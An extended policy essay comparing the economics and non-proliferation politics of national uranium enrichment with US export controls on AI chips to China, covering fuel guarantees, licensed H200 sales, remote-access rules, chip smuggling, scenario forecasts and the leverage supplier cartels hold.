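A utility with these costs should build only if it values a secure supply at $38 or more per SWU, or about $111 on the adjusted figure. If it built, it would pay $160 million to $470 million more for the same fuel over a plant's thirty-year life. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International has pointed out that savings of millions a year are very useful to utilities that compete with cheap gas and renewables.

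The utility might still see the plant as insurance. Von Hippel puts the loss from an idle reactor at $200 million a year or more. An extra $5.4 million a year would then be worth paying if the utility expected to lose a full year's supply at least once every 37 years, and an extra $16 million a year if it expected this at least once every 13 years.

A stock of finished fuel is usually better insurance than a national enrichment plant. A year's supply costs about $60 million, so holding it costs $3 million a year at 5 percent interest. The stock also protects the utility if a uranium mine or a fuel fabricator fails to deliver, which an enrichment plant doesn't. Swiss utilities, which trust the market less than American ones do, generally keep three to five years of fuel. A five-year stock costs about $15 million a year in interest, which von Hippel considers comparable to the extra cost of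 a small national plant.

### Large plants and spare capacity

Small plants are expensive partly because the same staff could run a much larger one. Brazil's plant was also expensive to build, at about $1,500 per SWU of yearly capacity. That was three times as much as the large plants that American and French companies were then building with centrifuges from Urenco, the British-Dutch-German enrichment company. Only Urenco and Russia had advanced centrifuges that they knew to be reliable, and nearly all of the centrifuges that Japan built for itself failed.

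The enrichment industry was even harder to enter with the older technology, gaseous diffusion. Rothwell (2009) explains in *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment* that diffusion made economic sense only on a huge scale, which kept states without nuclear weapons from considering enrichment at all. Centrifuges made much smaller plants competitive and used a fraction of the electricity. Governments that hosted enrichment firms then discouraged newcomers by other means. Rothwell argues that this protected the four firms that dominated the market, and that without it the old diffusion plants could have closed and prices could have been lower. The effort to deny newcomers the technology may therefore have made building their own plants slightly more attractive.

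By 2020 the world had far more enrichment capacity than it needed. The supplier figures in Macdonald's *More than We Need* (2021) add up to about 62 million SWU a year, against demand of about 51 million. The surplus could have fuelled more than seventy large reactors. Enrichment sold for about $50 per SWU on international markets, while a new national plant would cost at least $1,000 per SWU of yearly capacity. If the owner borrowed that money at 5 percent over thirty years, the repayments would come to about $65 per SWU, before any spending on staff or electricity. No commercial investor would build a plant on those terms, yet Macdonald found that the United States, South Korea and Saudi Arabia were all considering one.

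### What the price means to a government

One bomb requires about 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which takes roughly 5,000 SWU to produce. At the 2025 price, that much enrichment would cost about $540,000 if a supplier were willing to sell it for that purpose. An enrichment plant sized to fuel a single reactor could make enough for 28 bombs a year. A government that wants the option of making bombs is unlikely to give it up to save $5 million a year, or even $16 million.

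Iran is the extreme case. Vaez and Sadjadpour estimate in *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey* that its nuclear programme cost the country well over $100 billion in lost foreign investment and oil revenue. If Iran had built all twenty of the large reactors it planned and paid the same extra $5.4 million a year as Brazil to fuel each one, the extra cost would have taken more than 900 years to reach $100 billion. Iranian leaders did not agree to the full cost of the programme in advance, but they kept enriching as the losses grew.

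In February 2026 President Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors if it gave up enrichment. Iran refused, calling the offer "an assault on our dignity". Witkoff concluded that the Iranians wanted only to enrich.

In *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, Davenport (2026) thinks the refusal was not evidence of bad faith. Iran had long treated enrichment as a sovereign right, and it had little reason to trust the United States as a supplier. The United States had abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 while Iran was complying, and had joined Israeli air strikes in June 2025 during talks. The fuel would also have required a cooperation agreement that Congress could block. The United States and Israel attacked Iran within two days of the February meeting. By May, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Says U.S.,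 Iran Close to Deal*, Trump was suggesting that a twenty-year suspension of enrichment might be enough.

Even free fuel could not make up for Iran's distrust, whatever else Iran wanted from enrichment. Price may still matter to governments with weaker motives.

The range of countries that enrich uranium also suggests that low prices mainly deter commercial builders. *A New Approach to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Hartigan, Hinderstein et al., 2015) lists fifteen countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants. All except Germany, Japan and the Netherlands had run a nuclear weapons programme at some point. Germany and the Netherlands are partners in Urenco, which sells enrichment around the world, so Japan is the only country on the list that built a plant without either a weapons programme or a large export business. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the oldest plants were built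 before there was a market to buy from, and political pressure has kept some countries from building plants.

### Subsidies, fuel banks and buyouts

In *Market-based Policies for Non-Proliferation*, Wood, Seward and Otto (2016) suggest strengthening the commercial case against buyers building their own supply. They point out that most nuclear controls require or forbid conduct, and propose adding market incentives. Their options include subsidised enrichment, credits that give spent fuel a value, and new markets for scarce nuclear materials. They expect such incentives to be enough for most buyers, which would let governments save their more discriminatory tools for a few hard cases.

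A subsidy lowers m directly. A subsidy of $20 per SWU would have cost about $1 billion a year at 2020 levels of demand, and would have saved the owner of one large reactor $2.8 million. Limiting the subsidy to countries that might otherwise build their own enrichment plants would be much cheaper, but it would reward them for causing concern. Spent-fuel credits would address the plutonium route to a bomb. Spent fuel is normally a burden to its owner, so paying the owner to send it to an approved store could make reprocessing less appealing.

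Fuel guarantees try to lower s instead. In May 2006 the United States, France, Russia, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands proposed a plan to the IAEA. Timbie's *Preventing the Spread of Enrichment and Reprocessing* describes how it would work. Countries would keep buying fuel on the ordinary market. If a supplier stopped deliveries for reasons unrelated to non-proliferation, and normal commercial remedies failed, the buyer could ask the IAEA to help arrange a replacement. Enrichment companies would back one another up, with reserves of enriched uranium as a further backup. The United States was already diluting 17 tons of surplus highly enriched uranium into a reserve of about 290 tons of reactor-grade material, enough for about ten yearly reloads of a typical reactor.

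The plan was meant for countries that had chosen not to pursue enrichment or reprocessing. South Africa, Brazil and Argentina objected that it restricted their right to nuclear technology, and many other governments disliked a new division between countries with the technology and countries without it. Timbie describes the resulting dilemma. Limiting a guarantee to countries without enrichment or reprocessing plants gives them a stronger reason not to build them, but many of these countries will reject it. It is easier to agree on a guarantee open to everyone, but a country can accept it and enrich anyway.

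The suppliers could not promise much either. A reactor runs for decades, and most governments cannot legally commit to approving every export over that time. The six countries therefore offered only to try to allow and speed up deliveries, and not to oppose one another's deliveries.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, pledged $50 million for a fuel bank owned by the IAEA, on condition that others gave another $100 million. The total would buy two or three yearly reloads for one reactor. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010, and the agency took delivery of the fuel in Kazakhstan in 2019. The IAEA lets countries use the bank without giving up the right to enrich, which gives them less reason to forgo enrichment than a conditional offer would.

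In *Atomic Inducements*, Volpe (2017) argues that the United States should offer its allies a larger inducement, in the form of political, economic and military assistance, to give up enrichment and reprocessing. Volpe thinks that refusals and sanctions have become hard to use against allies. The offer has to come early, before a country has built facilities that it would want much more in return for giving up. Volpe thought buyouts were promising for Saudi Arabia and Jordan, but that Japan's and South Korea's programmes were already too mature.

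This proposal offers a larger incentive than a fuel discount, because security assistance can be worth billions to a government that would ignore a few million dollars. Volpe acknowledges a high risk of moral hazard, meaning that other countries may show an interest in enrichment in order to be rewarded for stopping. Many developing countries would also resist legally binding promises. And the assistance has to secure an actual renunciation of enrichment. The 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia came at the early stage Volpe recommends, but it did not rule out enrichment.

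### Sokolski's economic test

In *Market-Fortified Nonproliferation* (2007), Henry Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, argues that fuel guarantees solve the wrong problem. Reactor fuel, he writes, is easy to buy and stockpile, and makes up a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. The countries that had recently lost access to foreign fuel, including India, Iraq and North Korea, had lost it because of their own nuclear conduct. Sokolski thinks that diplomats who keep offering guarantees make fuel seem scarcer than it is, which helps governments justify plants that make no economic sense.

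Sokolski also asks what a supplier gains by subsidising the price. If suppliers have already conceded that every country has a right to make nuclear fuel, a discount probably won't persuade a country to give up that right. The subsidy would also encourage nuclear projects that could not compete with gas or other power sources.

Sokolski argues that the most dangerous nuclear projects are also the least economic. They include power reactors in countries rich in oil and gas, and fuel plants in countries with few reactors. He would have governments open power projects to competitive bidding and count all the costs, including insurance, security and waste. A large nuclear project that survived only on state money would be a cause for suspicion, and for alarm if the subsidies persisted. France took a similar position in 2004, when it began arguing that suppliers should transfer fuel-making technology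 only to countries with an energy need, a credible nuclear programme and an economically rational plan.

Sokolski (2010) notes in *Nuclear Power, Energy Markets, and Proliferation* that planners once expected 4,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, but almost nine-tenths of them were never built. Sokolski believes that market economics did more than any other force to keep most states from starting or completing large nuclear programmes, but accepts that this could change if nuclear power became the cheapest clean source of electricity.

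Iran's enrichment programme clearly fails the economic test. Iran began enriching before it had a large reactor running, and its known and inferred uranium deposits would supply one such reactor for only about ten years. Wood, Milazzo and colleagues (2007) concluded in *The Economics of Energy Independence for Iran* that the nuclear programme would not make the country energy independent, and might delay independence by diverting money from more urgent projects.

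Japan fails the test as well. Its plant reportedly enriched uranium at $150 per SWU in 1998, when the world price was about $85, a difference of about $68 million a year at full output of 1.05 million SWU. But Japan has few fossil fuels of its own, and it has had enrichment plants and large stocks of plutonium for decades without moving towards a bomb. Treating Japan like Iran would have been a serious mistake, even though its plants do leave it closer to a weapon.

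Brazil's plant would have roughly broken even at the 2008 price, lost heavily at $50 per SWU, and lost less at the price utilities paid in 2025. These price changes did not affect the plant's ability to make bomb material.

Domestic enrichment gives a country some protection against interruptions in its fuel supply, though often at a high price. In *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, a study for the US Department of Energy, Neff and Jacoby (1979) explain that an interruption does less harm when it comes early in fuel production. If a mine stops deliveries, a reactor can keep running for nearly two years on material already being processed, and longer with a stockpile. Losing enrichment, a later step, is more urgent. Sokolski therefore seems too quick to call the appeal to energy independence "nonsense" because most countries would have to import the reactors, the enrichment plant and the uranium.

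A government worried only about interruptions in supply should find a stockpile of several years of finished fuel attractive, as Swiss utilities do. If it insists on enrichment anyway, it may want national prestige, a future export business or the ability to build a bomb later. This reasoning applies only if the government can buy the stockpile. In Iran's case, Washington wanted Russia to deliver fuel only as the reactor needed it, probably because Iran could have fed a stock of low-enriched uranium into its own centrifuges and produced weapons-grade material more than three times as fast.

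The economic test also misses plants that make good commercial sense, as one in South Korea might. Macdonald, whose study Sokolski's centre published, warns that large civilian plants in South Korea, Japan or Saudi Arabia could switch to making weapons material very quickly. Outsiders can use economics to help judge why a government wants a plant, but not how dangerous the plant would be if the government later decided to use it for weapons.

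### The closed order book of 1974

In the early 1970s nearly every buyer outside the communist world depended on the United States for uranium enrichment. In mid-1974 the Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting new orders because it had committed all the output it expected from its plants. It also told some foreign customers, including Brazil, that their contracts were only conditional. The US government had hoped that private companies would build the next plants, and had been slow to expand its own.

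No reactor had to shut down as a result. Neff and Jacoby distinguish between short-term security, the ability to survive an interruption, and medium-term security, the ability to sign contracts for the next ten or twenty years and trust the seller to honour them. Most large nuclear countries could have kept their reactors running for three to six years after losing their uranium supply, and for several years after losing enrichment. The failure in 1974 was of medium-term security. A fuel bank holding two or three reloads would not have helped a government planning reactors that would need fuel into the next century.

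Brazil turned to West Germany, agreeing in 1975 to buy up to eight reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States objected to the deal. Brazil's military government had other reasons for wanting the technology, including rivalry with Argentina, but the American closure gave it a good commercial argument. The German enrichment process never succeeded commercially. The Brazilian navy secretly developed centrifuges instead, and later versions are used in the plant whose costs appear in the table above.

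Before the closure, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had formed the enrichment company Urenco, and France led a consortium called Eurodif. After 1974 these companies could offer an alternative to customers the United States had turned away. The new competition made fuel supplies more secure, which gave many countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants, but it also weakened American leverage. Rothwell argues that the industry should be concentrated enough to discourage new plants, but diverse enough that no one national group can dictate prices or non-proliferation policy. Rothwell doubts that a free market will produce this balance, and suggests that some international regulation may be necessary.

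Even the European supply was not reliable for everyone. In 1974 the shah of Iran lent Eurodif $1 billion in exchange for the right to buy a tenth of its output. After the 1979 revolution France refused to deliver, and Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home. Neff and Jacoby saw a similar problem in supplier policy as a whole. In 1977 Canada held back uranium that Japan and others had already contracted for, and suppliers were adding new non-proliferation conditions to their sales. These measures could make supply look less secure to customers, and so strengthen the case for building the plants that the suppliers wanted to prevent.

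The United States has since had to deal with an unreliable supplier itself. The *Enrichment Market Outlook* from UxC, a company that tracks nuclear fuel prices, predicts that no event will shape the market more than many utilities' decision to move away from Russian enrichment after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The change is slow, and Russia still supplied 26 percent of the enrichment that American utilities bought in 2025. The average price rose 11 percent that year.

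The US government has decided to pay for more uranium enrichment capacity at home. Centrus Energy's *Centrus Signs Contract with Department of Energy for $900 Million Award* (2026) announced a contract, signed in July 2026, that will help the company turn a small government-backed line of centrifuges into a commercial operation. The award is about 170 times the 2008 estimate of the extra yearly cost of fuelling one reactor from Brazil's plant. The United States already has nuclear weapons, so the plant will not create another nuclear-armed state. But American negotiators will find it harder to persuade South Korea or Saudi Arabia that the world market alone makes their fuel supply secure enough.

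## Whether to sell AI chips to a rival

American companies have lost most of their share of the nuclear market, but they still design most of the chips that train and run advanced AI models. China wants those chips, and its AI industry is the one Washington most wants to hold back. Since 2022 the US government has blocked sales of the best chips to China, allowed sales of weaker ones, licensed fairly powerful ones, and tried to stop Chinese firms from renting abroad the chips they could not buy. South Korea and Taiwan gave way to American nuclear pressure partly because they depended on American protection. China does not depend on that protection, so it is a harder test of market control.

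### Few makers and large orders

Very few firms can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC relies on to print the finest circuits. A rival that stole the design of an Nvidia chip would still need a factory able to produce it.

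AI developers also need chips in bulk. A large training run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of them for months, and serving a popular model takes more. Reynolds objected that a ban on nanotechnology would have to be perfect. Controls on chips can still work if some get through, because what a buyer can do depends heavily on how many it has. If a buyer wants a million chips and gets only 1,000 past the controls, it has a thousandth of what it wanted.

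Chips have no civilian grade comparable to reactor fuel, which must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb. The same processor can train a translation service or a model that attacks computer networks. American rules therefore sort chips by performance. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

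### From the 2022 controls to licensed sales

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and the tools for making advanced chips, to China. By default, it would refuse them. The limits covered both a chip's speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was legal to sell because it exchanged data more slowly than Nvidia's best chip, though it was nearly as fast otherwise. BIS restricted the H800 as well a year later. By then the Chinese developer DeepSeek had H800s, and it used 2,048 of them to train the base model for the one that made it famous in January 2025.

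The controls on tools would have achieved little if Chinese factories could have bought the same tools elsewhere. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes how the Biden administration negotiated controls with close allies that were also important to the chip industry. The Netherlands had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, and in September 2023 it began requiring licences for the best machines of the previous generation too. Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. In August 2023 Huawei, China's leading chip designer, released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from a Chinese factory, after much of the press had reported that American controls had "hobbled" China's chip industry. TSMC had reached that grade in 2018. The Chinese factory managed it with older machines, by printing each layer in several passes.

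In July 2025 the second Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China. Phenomenal World (2025) quotes a letter in which security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called this "a strategic misstep". Opinion had changed quickly since that March, when the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy and, according to Phenomenal World, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China leading American hardware.

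In January 2026 BIS went further and opened the way to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. Under the rule, printed in the Federal Register (2026), officials would consider applications case by case if they met several conditions:

- The chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of its shipments to American customers.
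- The sale does not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples before export.
- The buyer screens its own customers and keeps out unauthorised remote users.

The volume limit would allow China to buy up to a third of all the H200s sold in the two countries. Most of the other conditions protect American supply or require checks on what is shipped. The last condition is the main one governing what buyers do after delivery, and no body like the IAEA inspects Chinese data centres to see whether they comply.

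The government also collected a 25 percent tariff on the chips by routing them through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported in November that the company had since stopped these sales, without giving a reason or saying whether the halt was permanent.

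### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

A Chinese company can rent time over the internet on a chip in Malaysia, and until November 2026 this was largely legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the new rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text.

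*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The location of the data centre doesn't matter. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H200s, and linked data centres count as one. The licence requirement also applies if an owner who bought the chips for other customers later switches them to Chinese ones. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

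The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries would end up elsewhere. The rule formally cancelled most of a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on the trained parameters of AI models.

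The January and November rules fit together awkwardly. At roughly $30,000 a chip, Nvidia's licensed sales for one quarter would come to about 80,000 chips, which Chinese companies now own. A foreign data centre needs a licence to rent about 800 chips to the same companies.

### The case for selling and the case for withholding

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of selling. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". The case he and others make has four premises.

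1. Chinese firms will get computing power somehow, from Huawei if they can't get it from Nvidia.
2. If they can buy Nvidia's chips they will buy fewer of Huawei's, and Huawei will have less money and experience with which to improve.
3. Engineers who use Nvidia's chips write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that software to another company's chips is slow and expensive.
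4. The United States can later use this dependence by threatening to stop sales.

There is also a commercial argument for selling. An article in Lawfare cites Federal Reserve research which found that chip controls cut the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion, and it notes that firms spend more on research when they can sell to a larger market. The article proposes stricter controls, with an industrial policy to make up for the lost sales. The loss does not seem urgent for Nvidia, whose revenue was $57 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, when it sold China almost no AI chips. The licensed sales a year later would have been about 4 percent of that revenue.

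Supporters of export controls argue that selling chips helps China immediately, while the United States benefits only later, if China still depends on American chips when Washington wants something. Computing power limits which models a country can train and how many copies it can run, and a chip adds computing power as soon as it is in use. China can stop depending on American chips once its own are good enough, and its government has said for years that it intends to.

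This argument is much stronger if the next few years matter more than the ones after them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by a firm that researches the Chinese economy, traces the disagreement to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, and many China hawks think that models able to build their own successors could be months away and could give the leader a decisive advantage. They add that if such models are dangerous enough to require slower development, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Huang and those who agree with him see self-improvement as another step in the ordinary development of AI. If they are right, market share and software habits have decades to produce benefits.

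Both sides could be right about the direct effects, because selling H200s could strengthen Chinese AI this year and weaken Huawei over the next five years.

### Whether controls built up Huawei

Several writers argue that the controls have backfired. According to Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, uncertainty about American supply pushed Chinese firms towards domestic alternatives. Huawei gained the most, with growing demand and no foreign competition, and its executives have acknowledged the part American policy played. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* makes a similar case but concedes that the controls "undoubtedly bought time". The Federal Reserve research also found that Chinese firms turned to other suppliers, some of them Chinese.

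Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips fell from 95 percent to zero. This is good evidence that US export controls sent customers to Huawei, since firms so satisfied with Nvidia were unlikely to switch for commercial reasons. It is much weaker evidence that the controls gave China the ambition to make its own chips. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published targets for self-sufficiency in 2015, seven years before the US rules of October 2022.

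China's hesitation to buy American chips in 2025 partly tested the second premise of the case for selling. Two weeks after Washington agreed to resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over security risks in the chip. By September it had reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. Lutnick had said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found the remark insulting and that it contributed to their decision to discourage purchases.

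Beijing later let in $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in a single quarter. It seems to want enough American chips to cover a shortage, but not so many that Huawei loses its market. If so, American sales add to Chinese computing power without doing much to slow self-reliance, which is the worst combination for the United States. Chinese planners also can't treat Nvidia as a secure source after a ban, a redesign, a second ban, two reversals and a halt. As with enrichment, a buyer that distrusts its suppliers will pay far more than the market price to make its own.

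China still makes too few AI chips. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 that year. Nvidia was selling millions. Huawei's best chips are also less energy-efficient than Nvidia's, though China has plenty of electricity.

Huawei's chips are already good enough for some work, such as answering users' requests. In February 2025, Huawei's cloud business began offering DeepSeek's models on its own Ascend chips. Answering requests is easier than training a model because a developer can spread the requests over many separate groups of chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and a fault in a few can stop the rest. Using Huawei's chips to answer requests frees Nvidia chips for training.

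China's low output of AI chips supports both sides of the argument. Its dependence on American chips would last for some years, as Huang's case requires, but withholding them also does China more damage.

### Smuggled chips and foreign data centres

Chinese developers have always had some access to Nvidia chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is very roughly 750,000 to a million chips, depending on the chip model. Nanos, Patel and Sherman's firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks the chip industry and sells its data to investors and companies.

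Part of their evidence comes from customs records. China reports 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there, but the two countries count differently. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where they are going, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures for this trade. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reach China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers and about as much as a server with eight advanced Nvidia chips.

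Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips. The public figures therefore account for perhaps a quarter of the total, and the rest depends on earlier years and private data. Even the public part is around $3 billion per quarter, which is more than Nvidia's licensed sales. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source of diverted chips is the United States itself, through re-export.

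Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, shows how slowly the American government has acted. Officials began investigating in 2024 whether it was passing Nvidia chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list. The Commerce Department took another 17 months to put Megaspeed and six other companies, including a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, on the Entity List of firms that cannot receive American goods without a licence. By then Megaspeed had reportedly done $12 billion of business with Nvidia. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

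Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS listed the companies because of a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that any had occurred. Officials will now refuse licences for exports to the seven companies by default.

Chinese AI companies could openly rent computing on Nvidia chips abroad. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle* (Parekh, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. Parekh, a technology commentator, argues that most of this was a system the US government had chosen for good reasons. Nvidia had begun to tighten the terms before the November rule, reportedly telling data centre customers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds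 by imposing strict limits*). A company that met this condition could still earn nearly half its revenue from Chinese clients.

The November rule had quick effects. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans for such projects. A large gap remains, because a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China.

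Chip smuggling and rental support the claim that Chinese firms will get computing power somehow. But they weaken the claim that strict controls backfired, because strict controls were never in force. Chinese engineers kept using Nvidia's chips and writing software for them while the controls were supposedly driving them to Huawei. Smuggling and rental were also bad for Washington, since the chips strengthened Chinese AI while the US government set no conditions on their use and often didn't know who had them.

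In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) suggests that the American lead in frontier models, previously three to six months, is growing to nine now that the government and the AI companies are closing these routes together. This is more a forecast than a measurement, because the rules were only days old when Parekh wrote.

### Two policies through 2030

Rhodium Group tried to estimate how each policy would change the compute gap, meaning the computing power installed in the United States divided by the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In its transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, suppress smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium thinks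 either policy would first require closing off smuggling and unregulated rentals.

Under the transactional policy, the gap between American and Chinese computing power peaks at 7 times in 2027. Strict enforcement doubles the gap that year, from 6 times to 12. By 2030 the gap depends heavily on whether China manages to expand its own chip production. The table gives Chinese computing power as a percentage of American computing power.

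| Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030, transactional policy | Gap in 2030, strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Expands slowly | 5 times (20%) | 17 times (6%) |
| Expands successfully | 3 times (33%) | 5 times (20%) |

Policy and China's domestic production matter about equally in 2030, if the American total is about the same in every case. Successful production adds 13 or 14 points to China's share under either policy, and strict enforcement removes 13 or 14 points whether production succeeds or not. Rhodium Group calls domestic production the dominant variable by the end of the strict scenario, and the fall from 17 times to 5 does look dramatic, but the two effects are more even when measured in percentage points.

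The table treats policy and production as independent, but the second premise of the case for selling is that policy affects production. Suppose Huang is entirely right that strict controls would cause Chinese production to succeed and sales would cause it to stall. The relevant cells are then the top left and the bottom right, and the gap is 5 times in both. Enforcing the controls would leave the United States no worse off in 2030 and give it a much larger lead in 2027. If controls affect Chinese production only slightly, strict enforcement is clearly better at every date.

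This does not settle the matter, because the scenarios stop in 2030. In the bottom right cell, China would have a large chip industry of its own, which would keep growing and could begin to export, whereas in the top left cell it would still depend on American cloud companies. People who expect AI to develop over decades could reasonably prefer the top left outcome even though the gap is the same. Computing power is also only one ingredient of good AI, so a country with a fifth as much does not necessarily have AI that is five times worse.

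Rhodium Group thinks neither policy is likely in a pure form. Fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will probably keep Washington from committing to either, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance regardless.

### Whether dependence would give Washington leverage

The last premise of the case for selling gets the least attention, but the strategic argument relies on it. The leverage test for nuclear buyers, p × L > G, also applies to chips.

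The loss from a cut-off, L, is smaller for chips than for reactor fuel because the chips China already owns would keep working. Suppose China bought 100,000 chips a year for four years and each lasted five years. Two years after a cut-off, three-quarters of them would still be running. China would still lose the growth it had expected in its stock of chips, which is a serious loss in a race.

If a Chinese customer rented chips instead of buying them, the American cloud company could end its access the same day and would know who the customer was and how much computing it used. If the purpose of trade is to keep China dependent, renting chips through American companies works much better than selling H200s. The transactional scenario therefore fits the dependence argument better than the policy Washington followed for most of 2026.

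The chance that a breach leads to a cut-off, p, has been low. The Megaspeed case suggests that the government is slow to act when a large American company has sales at stake. China can also retaliate. American officials linked the return of the H20 in July 2025 to a deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. In this deal, the clearest example so far of leverage in the chip trade, China used at least as much leverage as the United States did.

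G, the gain from a breach, is the hardest part. The United States asked Taiwan to give up its nuclear weapons program but let it keep nuclear power. With chips, the valuable product and the dangerous capability are largely the same, so if Washington demanded restraint in AI, China would have to give up much of what it bought the chips for. Washington has also never said what conduct would lead it to cut off sales. The conditions on H200 sales concern customers and military users but do not limit how capable a Chinese model may become.

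In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) does name a demand, which is that both countries agree to slow AI development. Salib argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. Mutual limits would lower G, because China would give up less by slowing down if its rival did too. But the threat doesn't require years of sales beforehand. If the United States has been withholding chips, it can offer to release them in return for an agreement, as it did for the magnets.

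Advocates of selling have shown that Chinese companies like Nvidia's chips and would find it expensive to switch, but not that Beijing would change its conduct to keep them. Its treatment of the H20 suggests that it would rather accept a shortage. Supporters of controls have less to prove about leverage, since their case rests on delay. But those who also expect controls to bring China to an agreement need the evidence of leverage that advocates of selling lack.

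## Agreements among suppliers

Suppliers of nuclear and missile technology have formed cartels so that a buyer cannot escape one country's conditions by going to another. For the same reason, American limits on selling chipmaking tools to China depended on the Netherlands and Japan adopting similar ones.

Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) offers the fullest theory of when supplier cartels succeed. It divides the nuclear market into suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to regulate it. Gheorghe assumes that some governments want nuclear weapons, mainly for security, and asks how easily they can buy what they need. She argues that few countries acquired nuclear weapons after the mid-1970s because the great powers stopped suppliers from competing to sell the most dangerous goods.

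### How competition loosens terms

Gheorghe assumes that suppliers care most about market share, because they need it to get anything else they want from the trade. A buyer can afford only a few reactors, so one supplier's sale is a loss to the rest. The buyer can use this competition to get a lower price, which leaves more money for a military programme, or a larger reactor, which produces more spent fuel containing plutonium. It can also get looser safeguards. Even a supplier negotiating alone with the buyer knows that others would like the contract, so the buyer doesn't need to hold an open auction.

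To illustrate the buyer's advantage, Gheorghe uses the formula for combinations:

C(n, r) = n! / (r!(n − r)!)

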